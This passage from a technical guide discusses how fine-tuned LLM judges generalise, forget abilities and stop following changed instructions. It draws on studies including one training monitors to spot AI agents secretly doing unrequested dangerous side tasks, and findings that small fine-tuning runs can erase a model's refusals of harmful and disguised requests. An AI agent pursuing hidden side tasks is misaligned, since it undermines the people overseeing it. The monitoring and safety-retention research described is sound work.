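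The shop's new cases could contain new customer questions, new kinds of reply or both. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied these two changes separately in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same mathematics problem. The models learned to reproduce GPT-4o's explanations and verdicts on 70,000 pairs of answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

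These are the scores after supervised fine-tuning, with answers from older models in both training and testing. All the test answers were new, but half the tests used questions from the training set:

| Model | Untuned, training questions | Untuned, new questions | Tuned, training questions | Tuned, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 30.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.9 | 33.8 | 48.1 | 45.9 |
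| Mistral 24B | 41.0 | 40.8 | 52.2 | 47.5 |

The untuned scores show that the two sets of questions were about equally hard. On new questions, Llama kept 97 per cent of its gain over its untuned score, Ministral 85 per cent and Mistral 60 per cent. Each test had 2,500 pairs, so a drop of two points could be chance, but scores fell in nine of the ten supervised fine-tuning comparisons, four of which used 10,000 training pairs from a multiple-choice exam. A method that also trained on incorrect verdicts as examples to avoid gave much higher scores but larger drops. With answers from newer models, Mistral trained this way scored 81.3 per cent on training questions and 71.1 per cent on new ones.

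Customers often ask the same questions, such as where their order is. The shop should therefore keep all the replies to one question on the same side of the training/test split, as it would with near-duplicate replies.

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on answers from newer, stronger models, and every judge trained on older answers did worse. They conclude that tuned judges are not future-proof, but the untuned models' scores weaken this conclusion. On new mathematics questions, the three tuned models lost 4.2, 4.0 and 0.9 points when switched to newer answers, while their untuned versions lost 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7. The newer answers seem harder to judge with or without tuning. Retraining on newer answers raised scores by only 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning, but by 4.0 to 7.6 with the method that added incorrect verdicts.

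The shop's judge could still be useful with a new chatbot, but the judge's old accuracy figure might no longer apply, because the new chatbot's mistakes may be subtler.

### Features that happen to go with the label

New cases cause more trouble when the model has learned to rely on something that only happened to go with the label. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a simple formula for this. They assume that the feature and the relevant content are independent once the label is fixed, and that the model has learned the training probabilities exactly. Its score is then

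score = score from the relevant content + λ(s)

λ(s) = log [P(s | yes) / P(s | no)]

where s is the value of the incidental feature. Suppose the shop's old chatbot apologised in 40 per cent of the replies marked no and in 10 per cent of those marked yes. An apology then shifts the score by log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, and the absence of one shifts it by log(0.9/0.6), or +0.41.

A reply whose content deserves a score of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being a yes. The model would give it 80 per cent without an apology and 40 per cent with one, which turns the verdict into a no. This does little harm while apologies remain a sign of a bad reply, but if the new chatbot opens every reply with "Sorry to hear that", the model will reject many good ones.

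The shop can test whether the apology affects the score by having another model add or remove it in fifty replies, leaving everything else alone, and measuring the average change. By the formula, this should be about 1.79 here. If the apology does matter, the shop can judge both versions of each reply and average the two probabilities, which gives 60 per cent in this example. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an average with fixed weights ranks cases as well as the best predictor that ignores the feature. The probabilities are generally miscalibrated, though, so the threshold may need adjusting. A model trained on 300 labels won't satisfy the assumptions exactly, and the test only finds features that someone has thought of.

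Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four tuned judges on pairs in which the incorrect answer was the more fluent or detailed one. The judges chose correctly in 16.5 to 46.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the test set, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 scored 64 to 77 per cent. The comparison doesn't include the judges' own base models, so tuning may not have caused the weakness. The shop should still make sure that its test set contains plenty of polished but incorrect answers, like the reply about the lamp's guarantee.

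### A related question

Martin and Roger's study is the most useful one on what happens when the question changes. They used LoRA to train Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters to give one-token answers. Two of their datasets had 50,000 invented conversations each, labelled in one for whether the user wanted help with a cyber attack and in the other for whether the user wanted help with a chemical weapon. Another had 25,000 film reviews, labelled as positive or negative.

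The target task was to spot an AI agent doing something dangerous that nobody had asked for. The data consisted of about 4,000 transcripts of agents working on coding tasks in four environments. Two environments were used for training and the other two for testing, so even the model trained on the target task was tested on environments it had not seen in training.

Training on cyber-attack conversations alone produced 75 per cent of the AUC improvement that came from training on the target task. As an invented example, if the untrained model had an AUC of 0.70 and a model trained on the target task's agent transcripts had 0.90, a model trained on cyber-attack conversations would have 0.85. That model would have been trained on a different question and without any agent transcripts. The other datasets transferred less, and Martin and Roger attribute the difference to how close each dataset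 is to the target task.

Training on the film reviews helped the model surprisingly well on a test of whether it could spot hidden work on a mathematics problem within reasoning about a biology question. A similar subject is therefore not a perfect guide to what will transfer. Martin and Roger think the training helped partly because the untrained model was very badly calibrated on that test, but better calibration alone can't explain a higher AUC.

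Labels for a neighbouring question also helped when some labels for the target task were available. Performance was still improving with 14 cyber cases for every agent transcript, as long as each case had the prompt for its own question. This is promising for someone with few labels, such as the shop, which could add a public dataset on whether answers are relevant to questions and keep its own 300 replies for teaching the staff member's standard. The 14-to-1 ratio may not work as well with 300 target cases as it did with thousands.

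The benefits also extended to other ways of answering. When Martin and Roger let the 8B model reason before giving a score from 0 to 100, one-token training on cyber harm raised its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94, even though no training target contained any reasoning. To find the source of such gains, they had models reason about the same transcript eight times. Before training, a model detected an agent's unrequested side task in only some attempts. After training, it detected the task in nearly every attempt and was more likely to give a high score when it did. Its scores for harmless transcripts also rose slightly, but stayed well below the halfway mark.

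Summaries changed in a similar way. The model trained on cyber harm mentioned dangerous actions no more often than before, but it more often described them as suspicious. Training on the target task made both more frequent. The one-word labels had evidently changed what the model treated as worth flagging, as well as which word it gave as an answer.

Because reasoning improved the verdicts, the researchers could train a model without any correct labels. They had the model label cases after reasoning, trained it to give those labels in one token, and repeated this five times. The resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on the correct labels. The shop could use this method to get more from a small budget, but like Wen and colleagues' self-labelling method, it can't reveal an unwritten house rule.

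Most of these experiments used one family of models. In preliminary tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that always reasons before it answers, the gains in its reasoned verdicts were much smaller and less consistent. The results show that a trained judgement can carry over to a related question, but they don't give a transfer rate the shop could rely on.

### Overflowing: a wider rule than the prompt states

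Martin and Roger call it overflowing when a model applies a wider rule than the one in its prompt. A model trained to spot cyber attacks also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, even though the prompt asked only about cyber attacks.

The training data make this mistake easy. The conversations labelled 1 were requests for help with an attack. Those labelled 0 included questions about defending a system, studying security or testing it with permission. Whether a request was harmful was therefore enough to predict the label:

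| Request | Harmful? | About computers? | Correct answer to "Is this a cyber attack?" | Type of case in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal someone's password | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Protect a server from attack | no | yes | no | yes |
| Make a chemical weapon | yes | no | no | no |

The rules "harmful" and "harmful and about computers" give the same answers on the first two rows, so they have the same training loss. They differ only on the third row. Training raises the score for features that harmful requests share, and no training example lowers it for other kinds of harm. The instruction contains the word "cyber", but the model can reach a low loss without using it.

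The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose that nearly all the rude replies among the 300, and nearly all those with a wrong price, also missed the question. The labels for "Does this reply answer the question?" would then be almost the same as those for "Is this a good reply?" The tuned model might reject a rude reply that answers the question perfectly, and testing it on the held-back replies wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they come from the same collection. In a set this small, adding a few replies that are rude but answer the question might noticeably change what the model learns.

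Overflowing is sometimes useful. A model needs the wider rule, among other things, for its training on cyber attacks to help it judge AI agents. The same tendency can therefore look like useful transfer in one test and a false alarm in another. Overflowing becomes a problem when the user needs the narrow answer, for instance because a different team handles each kind of harm.

### Sticking: the old answer to a new question

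A more serious failure is when a model keeps applying the trained judgement after the question changes. Martin and Roger trained models to spot harmful requests, then showed them similar conversations with the question "Is the user French?". The models still answered yes to the harmful ones, though they had answered this question correctly before training.

A model trained with a single instruction can learn to ignore it and link the content directly to the label. To see how this plays out with a new question, think of the tuned model's score as

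score = untuned score for the new question + k × (change that training made under the old question)

where k is the share of the learned change that survives the new wording. This is a simplification, but it shows how the two questions compete. Suppose the untuned model gives "The user is French" a score of −3 for a certain harmful request, which is a 5 per cent chance of a yes. Training raised that request's score under the old question by 5. If 80 per cent of the change survives, the new score is +1 and the model answers yes. If only 20 per cent survives, the score is −2 and the answer is still no.

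The change persists more easily when the new cases resemble the training cases, because they share more of the features that training acted on. Martin and Roger use this similarity effect to explain why the model's tendency to keep answering its old question didn't spoil their transfer results. The agent transcripts looked quite different from the conversations about cyber attacks, so the model was less likely to fall back on that question. The tuned model may therefore be more likely to answer a new question when the material is unfamiliar than when it resembles the training cases.

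Asked whether the customer in the lamp record wants to know about returning something, the model should answer yes. A stuck model would answer no, because that was the record's label in training. If the shop used the stuck model's answers to count questions about returns, it would undercount the ones its chatbot handled badly.

Martin and Roger's model kept its performance when the instruction was paraphrased, but it could still have been sticking to its trained judgement. A paraphrase asks for the same answer as before, so a model that ignores the instruction would do just as well.

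### Rules in the prompt

Guard models, which check text or images for forbidden content, provide a close parallel. An organisation can put its own rules in the prompt and change them later, but this works only if the model follows the new version. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking cases that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the prompt and checking whether the verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed in 64 per cent of cases with Qwen3-4B, which was not trained as a guard, and in 82 per cent when that model reasoned first. It changed in 36 per cent with DynaGuard-8B, which was specially trained to apply rules in the prompt.

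Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 72.8 per cent without reasoning and hardly changed with reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened the ability to reason about rules. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training. DynaGuard was still the most accurate of these models with the rules in their original order, so testing it only in that order would not have revealed the weakness.

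A model's verdict can also stay the same when its criterion is completely reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the grading rule but left the conversation and the reply unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8 per cent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 per cent with LLaMA. Some of the reversed rules may have been faulty, since another model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

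### Training the model to keep reading the question

Martin and Roger largely corrected both failures, the overflowing and the sticking, by following the classification training with general training on ordinary instructions and full-length answers. This made the models only slightly worse at the original classification task. A model can't do well on thousands of different instructions by ignoring them, so the general training probably makes its answers depend more on the instruction again. In the one experiment whose sizes they report, this stage used 200,000 general examples after 3,000 classification cases, far more than the shop would want to use.

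A less resource-intensive approach addresses the cause directly by giving the model the same case with different questions. *SingGuard* (2026) describes this for a guard model. The researchers edited the rules for a case and relabelled it to match. Some edits turned an unsafe case into a safe one, some did the reverse, and others left the label unchanged. They also wrote rules on subjects outside the original list. The content alone then no longer predicts the label, so the model has to use the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that similar training, with closely matched pairs of cases, made an image model better at following changed rules.

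The shop could do this with the replies it already has. For each of 100 replies, it could add a second record that replaces "Does this reply answer the question asked?" with a different question, such as "Does the customer ask about a return?", chosen so that the two answers often differ. The second question is easy, so labelling those records would take minutes. Neither guard-model study shows whether 100 extra records would be enough, but they would at least make the training loss depend on whether the model uses the question.

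### Models tuned to grade other models

Sticking looks a lot like a problem that Huang and colleagues described in 2024. They argued that a model tuned as a judge turns into a "task-specific classifier", which fits its training data but no longer follows instructions in general. They tested four public judges with 7 or 13 billion weights, built on models that are now several generations old. The training questions for one of them, PandaLM, came from a collection of 52,000 instructions.

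Some of the judges had learned to compare two answers, and others to grade one answer at a time. The first set of scores below is accuracy at choosing between two answers, and the second is the correlation with GPT-4's grades for single answers:

| Judge | Trained to | Choosing between two answers | Grading one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | compare | 82.4% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | compare | 66.4% | 0.42 |
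| Auto-J-13B | do both | 77.8% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | grade | 24.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | – | 84.2% | 0.74 |

Prometheus was only 24.6 per cent accurate when asked to compare answers, but its accuracy rose to 54.2 per cent when the researchers had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades. Much of its judgement had survived, but the unfamiliar form of the question had kept the model from using it. The shop should likewise turn a new request into the trained form where it can. To choose between two replies, for example, it can score each one with the usual prompt and take the higher.

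To test the "classifier" claim, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on the same data. Two used Vicuna-7B, one writing its verdict as text and the other using a new scoring layer. The third was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of the size and can't write text. On JudgeLM's test the three scored 82.4, 82.2 and 81.3 per cent, and their verdicts agreed much more with one another than with GPT-4's.

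A small classifier can learn the same job, but this doesn't show that training destroyed the larger model's other abilities, because any two models that learn the same labels well will tend to agree. Changing the criterion in the prompt tests this more directly. Asking Auto-J and Prometheus specifically about factual accuracy or toxicity gave roughly the same results as their original general prompts. The one large exception was a safety test, where the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8 to 86.9 per cent, so the model was still responding to at least some of its instructions.

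Adding solved examples to the prompt can also lower accuracy. JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 82.4 to 68.6 per cent on its own test, and from 68.2 to 41.1 per cent on PandaLM's. Huang and colleagues treat this as a weakness of tuned judges, but GPT-4's accuracy also fell on PandaLM's test, from 75.8 to 64.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues found that their tuned Llama models gained little from in-context examples and often did worse with them. If a model has been trained on 300 examples, putting a few of them back into the prompt may not help.

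A later study is kinder to tuned judges, though it measured something else. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, checked whether judges contradict themselves. They took 650 questions with six answers each and had the judge compare every pair of answers twice, in both orders. If the judge prefers the first answer in one order, it should prefer the second when they swap places. The table gives the share of pairs for which this failed, in the harder of their two tests, where all six answers came from the same model:

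| Base model | Untuned | Tuned judge | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | M-Prometheus-3B | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | JudgeLRM-3B | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | M-Prometheus-7B | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | JudgeLRM-7B | 0.643 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.765 | Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 0.592 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.573 | Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.440 |

Five of the six tuned judges were more consistent than their base models, but JudgeLRM-3B was less consistent. Feng and colleagues suspect that this smaller model was more vulnerable to flaws in its training data. None of the tuned judges was as consistent as Qwen3-4B, a newer model without judge training that contradicted itself on 38.8% of pairs, so starting from a better model can evidently help more than tuning an old one.

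A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always prefers the longer answer would pass the order test with hardly any contradictions. A model stuck on its trained task can likewise be perfectly consistent while answering the wrong question. The study therefore doesn't refute Huang and colleagues, because tuning can make a judge more consistent on the task it has learned and less responsive to instructions for a different one.

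Yang and colleagues found an extreme version of that second effect. Their models trained on judgement tasks scored almost zero when asked to write summaries or questions, because they mostly produced classification labels. Models trained to write could generally still classify. But the comparison favours the models trained to write, because the researchers scored classification by choosing the most probable permitted label, so a model couldn't fail by answering in the wrong format.

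The prompts also contributed. Every task's prompt began with the same symbols, which may have acted as a cue to produce a label. With more distinct prompts, the model trained on reviews began to write summaries again, though it still failed to write questions. The learning rate was 0.002, twenty times Martin and Roger's starting rate, which may help explain why training on one-word answers ruined the model's writing in this experiment but improved summaries in theirs.

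### Which changes to trust, and how to check them

The shop can reasonably use its tuned model on new replies to the trained question, in the trained template. When the chatbot or the product range changes, the shop should have the staff member mark about fifty fresh replies and run both the tuned and untuned models on them. Fifty labels are enough to reveal a collapse in performance, but not a five-point drop. If both models get worse, the new replies are probably harder. If only the tuned model gets worse, it may have relied on some feature of the old replies.

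The tuned model may well beat the untuned one on a related question, such as whether a reply is helpful, but the shop needs fresh labels for that question to find out. It should first compare the two models' AUCs and then set a new threshold, since the staff member's strictness about one question may be wrong for another.

The shop shouldn't use the tuned model to answer a different question about the same exchanges unless its training included several questions. LoRA makes this easy to work around because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The shop can switch the adapter on for the trained question and off for everything else.

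An ordinary accuracy test can miss sticking. Suppose the old and new questions have the same correct answer for 80 of 100 replies. A model that still answers the old question would then score 80 per cent on the new one, which might seem decent. The shop should instead test the model on replies for which the two answers differ. A completely stuck model would get all of these wrong. If the untuned model gets 17 out of 20 right and the tuned one gets 5, there is little doubt that the tuned model is sticking to the old question.

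A quicker version needs no new labels. The shop can ask the tuned model "Does this reply fail to answer the question asked?" and count how many verdicts flip. It should also run the test on the untuned model, because some models handle negative questions badly even before tuning.

Testing whether the model applies its trained judgement too broadly requires cases that the training set lacked. Someone at the shop could write twenty replies that answer the question but are rude, badly spelt or wrong about the price, and count how many the model rejects. The written instruction has to determine which rejections are correct. If the staff member would also reject a reply with the wrong price, the model has learned her standard properly and the error is in the prompt.

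Checking the model's confidence can catch some of the remaining errors. Huang and colleagues compared each tuned judge's uncertainty with that of its base model and sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5 per cent, close to the 78.9 per cent that GPT-4 reached by judging everything. The shop could send its uncertain replies to the staff member in the same way. This would do little against sticking, where the model can confidently give a correct answer to a different question from the one it was asked.

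## Which general abilities are lost, and whether they are gone

Besides marking replies, the shop's model may also write to customers, answer factual questions from memory and turn down requests it shouldn't help with. Training on 300 verdicts could damage any of these abilities without lowering the model's score on the trained question, so the shop has to test them separately.

### Tests before and after training

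Researchers measure forgetting by running the same tests, unrelated to the training task, before and after training. Common choices are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and IFEval, which tests whether a model's responses meet requested conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Most evaluations also include mathematics and programming problems.

Comparing average scores understates the damage if training also corrects some old mistakes. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore track each question separately. They count questions that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and questions that go from wrong to right as "backward transfer". Suppose the shop's model gets 160 of 200 four-option questions right before training and 156 afterwards. Its accuracy has fallen by only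 2 points, but it may have lost 16 right answers and gained 12 new ones, which would mean it forgot 8 per cent of the questions.

Some of those 16 were probably lucky guesses in the first place. A model that guesses evenly among k options makes one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so the forgetting to expect from luck alone is

(share wrong before) / (k − 1) × (share wrong after)

In this example that is 0.20 / 3 × 0.22, or about 1.5 per cent, which leaves 6.5 per cent as real forgetting. The correction is much larger for yes/no questions, where two models answering at random would show 25 per cent forgetting, all of it due to chance.

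Real models don't guess evenly, so the correction is only approximate. Harmon and colleagues also sampled the models' words with some randomness, so even an untrained model would change some answers between two runs. The shop can avoid this by always taking the most probable token, or measure it by running the untrained model twice and counting the answers that change.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

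Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, used full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,674 chemistry questions in one experiment and 1,501 bar-exam questions with explanations in another. They then ran nine general tests. The scores below are for the settings that gave the best balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities:

| Test | Type of answer | Before | After chemistry | After bar exam |
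|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | choice | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | choice | 62.0 | 61.4 | 60.9 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | choice | 71.0 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | choice | 47.9 | 45.4 | 39.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | written | 73.3 | 64.2 | 50.4 |
| Programming (MBPP and HumanEval) | written | 60.1 | 65.9 | 45.4 |
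| Mathematics (MATH) | written | 72.3 | 70.2 | 52.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | written | 77.2 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Resisting disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | written | 21.5 | 18.0 | 10.7 |

After the bar-exam training, scores fell by an average of 2.4 points on the four multiple-choice tests and 16 points on the five written tests. MMLU fell by only 0.2 points while instruction following fell by 23, so checking MMLU alone would have missed the loss. At the highest learning rate in the study, scores on the written tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method, and scores on the multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8.

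Part of the reason is that a multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of a few given answers, so a model can pass it even if it would never have written any of them. A written answer requires hundreds of correct tokens in a row, in a form the grader can read. If training added a 0.1 per cent chance at each token of an error that ruins the answer, about a quarter of 300-token answers would fail.

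The two groups of tests also cover different subjects, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the type of answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability with both types of answer, which would help distinguish lost knowledge from trouble expressing it.

### Sixty-four tagged sentences

These training sets were five to nine times the size of the shop's. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* reports much worse forgetting with far less data. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained Gemma 3 4B on part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into 17 classes such as noun and verb. They tracked forgetting with Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that the model has to answer from memory.

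When fully fine-tuned on 64 sentences, the model soon learned to tag new sentences accurately, but its score on the factual questions fell to zero. Training on anything from 16 to 256 sentences made its general abilities collapse within a few steps. When Bohnet and colleagues gave the model a different task, it tagged the words of the instruction instead of following it.

Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 didn't solve the problem. At 0.0005, the model learned tagging poorly and still forgot a great deal. At 0.0001, it avoided the severe forgetting but didn't learn to tag.

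A model can also forget without learning anything useful. In a harder task, the model had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. It quickly got every training sentence right and rapidly lost its general abilities, but its accuracy on new sentences was close to zero after training on 16 examples and only about 20 per cent after 1,024.

LoRA did much better with 64 sentences: the model learned to tag and kept its factual score. With 512 sentences, the factual score began to fall after about 400 steps and dropped below 20 per cent. Tagging accuracy peaked with 8,192 sentences, but at that size the model had lost much of its ability to answer the factual questions. Putting solved examples in the prompt avoids this trade-off. Without fine-tuning on tagging, the model reached 83.5 per cent tagging accuracy with one example and 89.4 per cent with 128.

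These experiments used one small model, and each curve comes from a single run that the researchers chose as representative. They deliberately left out early stopping, which would have ended training before the worst of the damage. They also used high learning rates. Their rate for full fine-tuning, 0.001, is ten times the highest that Joshi and colleagues tried, which already caused catastrophic forgetting.

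Tagging is also quite different from giving a verdict, because the model has to learn to respond to a sentence with a long string of labels, which would be an odd response to most prompts. Bohnet and colleagues tested some LoRA models with and without a written instruction, and describe the instruction as an addition to the normal test. This suggests that the training prompts contained only the sentence. If so, the model had no way to learn that it should tag some texts and answer others.

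### Forty-two thousand labels and no measurable loss

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 42,000 one-token labels for harmful cyber requests, and found no loss on either of the general tests they ran:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 0.595 | 0.596 |

The first difference is well within the margin of error. The second is about as large as the margin, but it is a tiny gain, so neither test suggests a loss. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage, but that can't explain the result because IFEval requires written answers.

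But models trained on the same kind of data kept flagging harmful requests even when asked whether the user was French. IFEval couldn't have revealed this, because its prompts look nothing like the training conversations. A model can evidently keep its general abilities and still stop following instructions on material close to its training task. The shop should therefore test its model on other questions about customer exchanges as well as on general benchmarks.

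Adapters and short labels don't guarantee a result this good. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, trained LoRA adapters for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on twelve separate datasets, using the same settings for each and usually 4,000 examples. The table shows six of them, all classification or multiple-choice tasks:

| Training task | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
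| None | 71.8 | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Detecting hate speech | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sorting requests to a voice assistant | 61.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Sorting contract clauses | 55.0 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| Sorting questions to a bank | 27.3 | 15.0 | 43.3 | 47.6 |
| Recognising spoken-style commands | 68.9 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Answering medical exam questions | 69.5 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 62.8 |

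Training the model to detect hate speech, an ordinary moderation task, wiped out its scores in mathematics and programming. Training on the medical questions with the same settings did almost no harm, possibly because medical exam questions resemble the general tests and so gave the model practice for them. Each adapter comes from one seed, so chance may also have played a part.

The bank questions are an exception to the pattern Joshi and colleagues found. The MMLU score fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while programming held up fairly well. Several other multiple-choice scores hardly changed, including school science, which went from 95.2 to 95.0. On MMLU, the model normally chooses a letter, while the science test compares the probabilities of the full answers. The model may therefore have kept the knowledge but lost the habit of matching answers to letters.

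### What could explain the difference

The training set-ups differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Method | Learning rate | Training data | Effect on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | full | 0.001 | 64 tagged sentences | factual answers fell to zero |
| Bohnet and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | LoRA, rank 4 | 0.005 | 64 tagged sentences | factual answers stayed stable |
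| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.0003 | 4,000 hate-speech labels | mathematics and programming fell to zero |
| Martin and Roger | Qwen3-8B | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.0001 | 42,000 cyber-harm labels | no measurable loss |

The number of examples doesn't explain the harm, since the largest training set did the least. The number of steps doesn't explain it either, since the hate-speech adapter trained for about 500 steps and one pass through Martin and Roger's data would take about 650.

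Using an adapter probably helped limit forgetting. Bohnet and colleagues found that full fine-tuning changed the weights more than ten times as much as LoRA did. But the other two studies with labels both used LoRA, and only one found severe forgetting.

Short targets may also help a model keep its general abilities. Martin and Roger trained their model only on what to say first after a detailed classification prompt. The prompt told the model to reply with only 1 or 0, which an instruction-tuned model can already do, so training would not need to change much about how the model responds in general. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, started from a base model, which had no instruction tuning to help it distinguish between tasks.

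But long targets don't always cause forgetting. Harmon and colleagues tested Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights that other teams had tuned on roughly 800 to 1,000 long worked solutions. These models forgot little in any category. Worked solutions are much closer to what the models already write than strings of grammatical tags are.

The learning rate is a likely cause. Tang and colleagues used three times Martin and Roger's rate, and Joshi and colleagues found that lower rates could give similar gains with much less forgetting. But the LoRA model trained on 64 tagged sentences had the highest rate of the three and still kept its factual score, so the rate can't be the whole explanation. No study has varied these factors one at a time on a few hundred one-word labels, so the shop can't assume its run will resemble Martin and Roger's.

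### Refusals of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken these refusals even if the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that ten examples about a model's identity could drastically weaken its refusals, according to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). By comparison, safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples.

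Joshi and colleagues found a milder version of this in a newer model trained on ordinary data. Training on bar-exam questions lowered the score for refusing harmful requests by 12 points and roughly halved the already low score for resisting disguised ones. Training on chemistry questions lowered the two scores by 2.1 and 3.6 points, respectively. The researchers had picked these training settings for good retention, so more aggressive training could do more harm.

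Martin and Roger's two general tests don't cover refusals, so their reassuring scores don't show whether the model still refuses when it should. This hardly matters for a model that only answers yes or no. But if the shop's chatbot ran with the adapter switched on, a customer could be talking to a model with weaker safeguards, and the shop's accuracy figures wouldn't reflect that.

Refusals can also come back quickly. Zheng and colleagues reproduced the loss in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which went from refusing every harmful test request to refusing none. They then trained it on ten new harmful requests, each paired with a refusal from the original model, and the refusal rate rose to about 99 per cent. Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model everything it had learned about harmful requests, so much of that learning had probably survived. But a model that refused everything would also score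 100 per cent on this test, so one would have to test harmless requests as well to show that the model's old judgement had returned.

### The wrong task or the wrong answer

When a model fails a test after training, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may no longer be using that knowledge for the task in the prompt. A simple way to write this is

score = P(model attempts the right task) × P(answer is right, if it does)

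Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model attempts the right task 95 per cent of the time, and answers correctly in 60 per cent of those attempts. Its score is 57 per cent. If fine-tuning lowers the first rate to 10 per cent and doesn't change the second, the score falls to 6 per cent, and the model appears to have lost nearly all its knowledge. Zheng and colleagues describe performance as the sum of "task alignment" and underlying knowledge, but multiplying the two seems to fit better, because a model that attempts the wrong task scores zero however much it knows.

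The factual score in the tagging experiment may be an extreme case. A model that tags the words of a question instead of answering it gets the question wrong even if it knows the answer, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made an influential case for this view in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). In Harmon and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning skews how the model infers which task to do, but doesn't erase its abilities. If so, a prompt that makes the task more obvious should help recover them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kotha and colleagues found a different prompt could restore lost abilities. The view also fits a result from Yang and colleagues, whose Llama model, trained on reviews, began writing summaries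 again once the prompts for different tasks looked less alike.

Harmon and colleagues saw similar failures when they read individual answers. Some models tuned for programming answered factual questions inside blocks of code, and others gave a number when the test required the letter beside it. The measured amount of forgetting therefore depended heavily on how the grading program extracted the answer. The researchers warn that their measure can't distinguish an answer the model has lost from one it failed to produce.

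### A test with invented people

Ordinary questions are a poor way to test whether forgotten knowledge is really gone, because nobody knows exactly what a model learned in pre-training. Zheng and colleagues therefore invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. After that, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data.

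Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. To see whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from different points in training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions for one epoch, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts would still have failed.

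The copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100 per cent, and the one from the end of training recovered to 96 per cent. The sudden collapse had therefore destroyed almost no knowledge, although the model lost a little knowledge over the tens of thousands of steps that followed. Zheng and colleagues also found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had, which fits their view that these steps mostly undid that training.

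This is the clearest evidence that sudden forgetting can be a failure to use knowledge, but it concerns simple facts, such as birthdays, in a model built for the experiment. Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps, and that kind of ability might not survive as well.

### How an answer can become hidden

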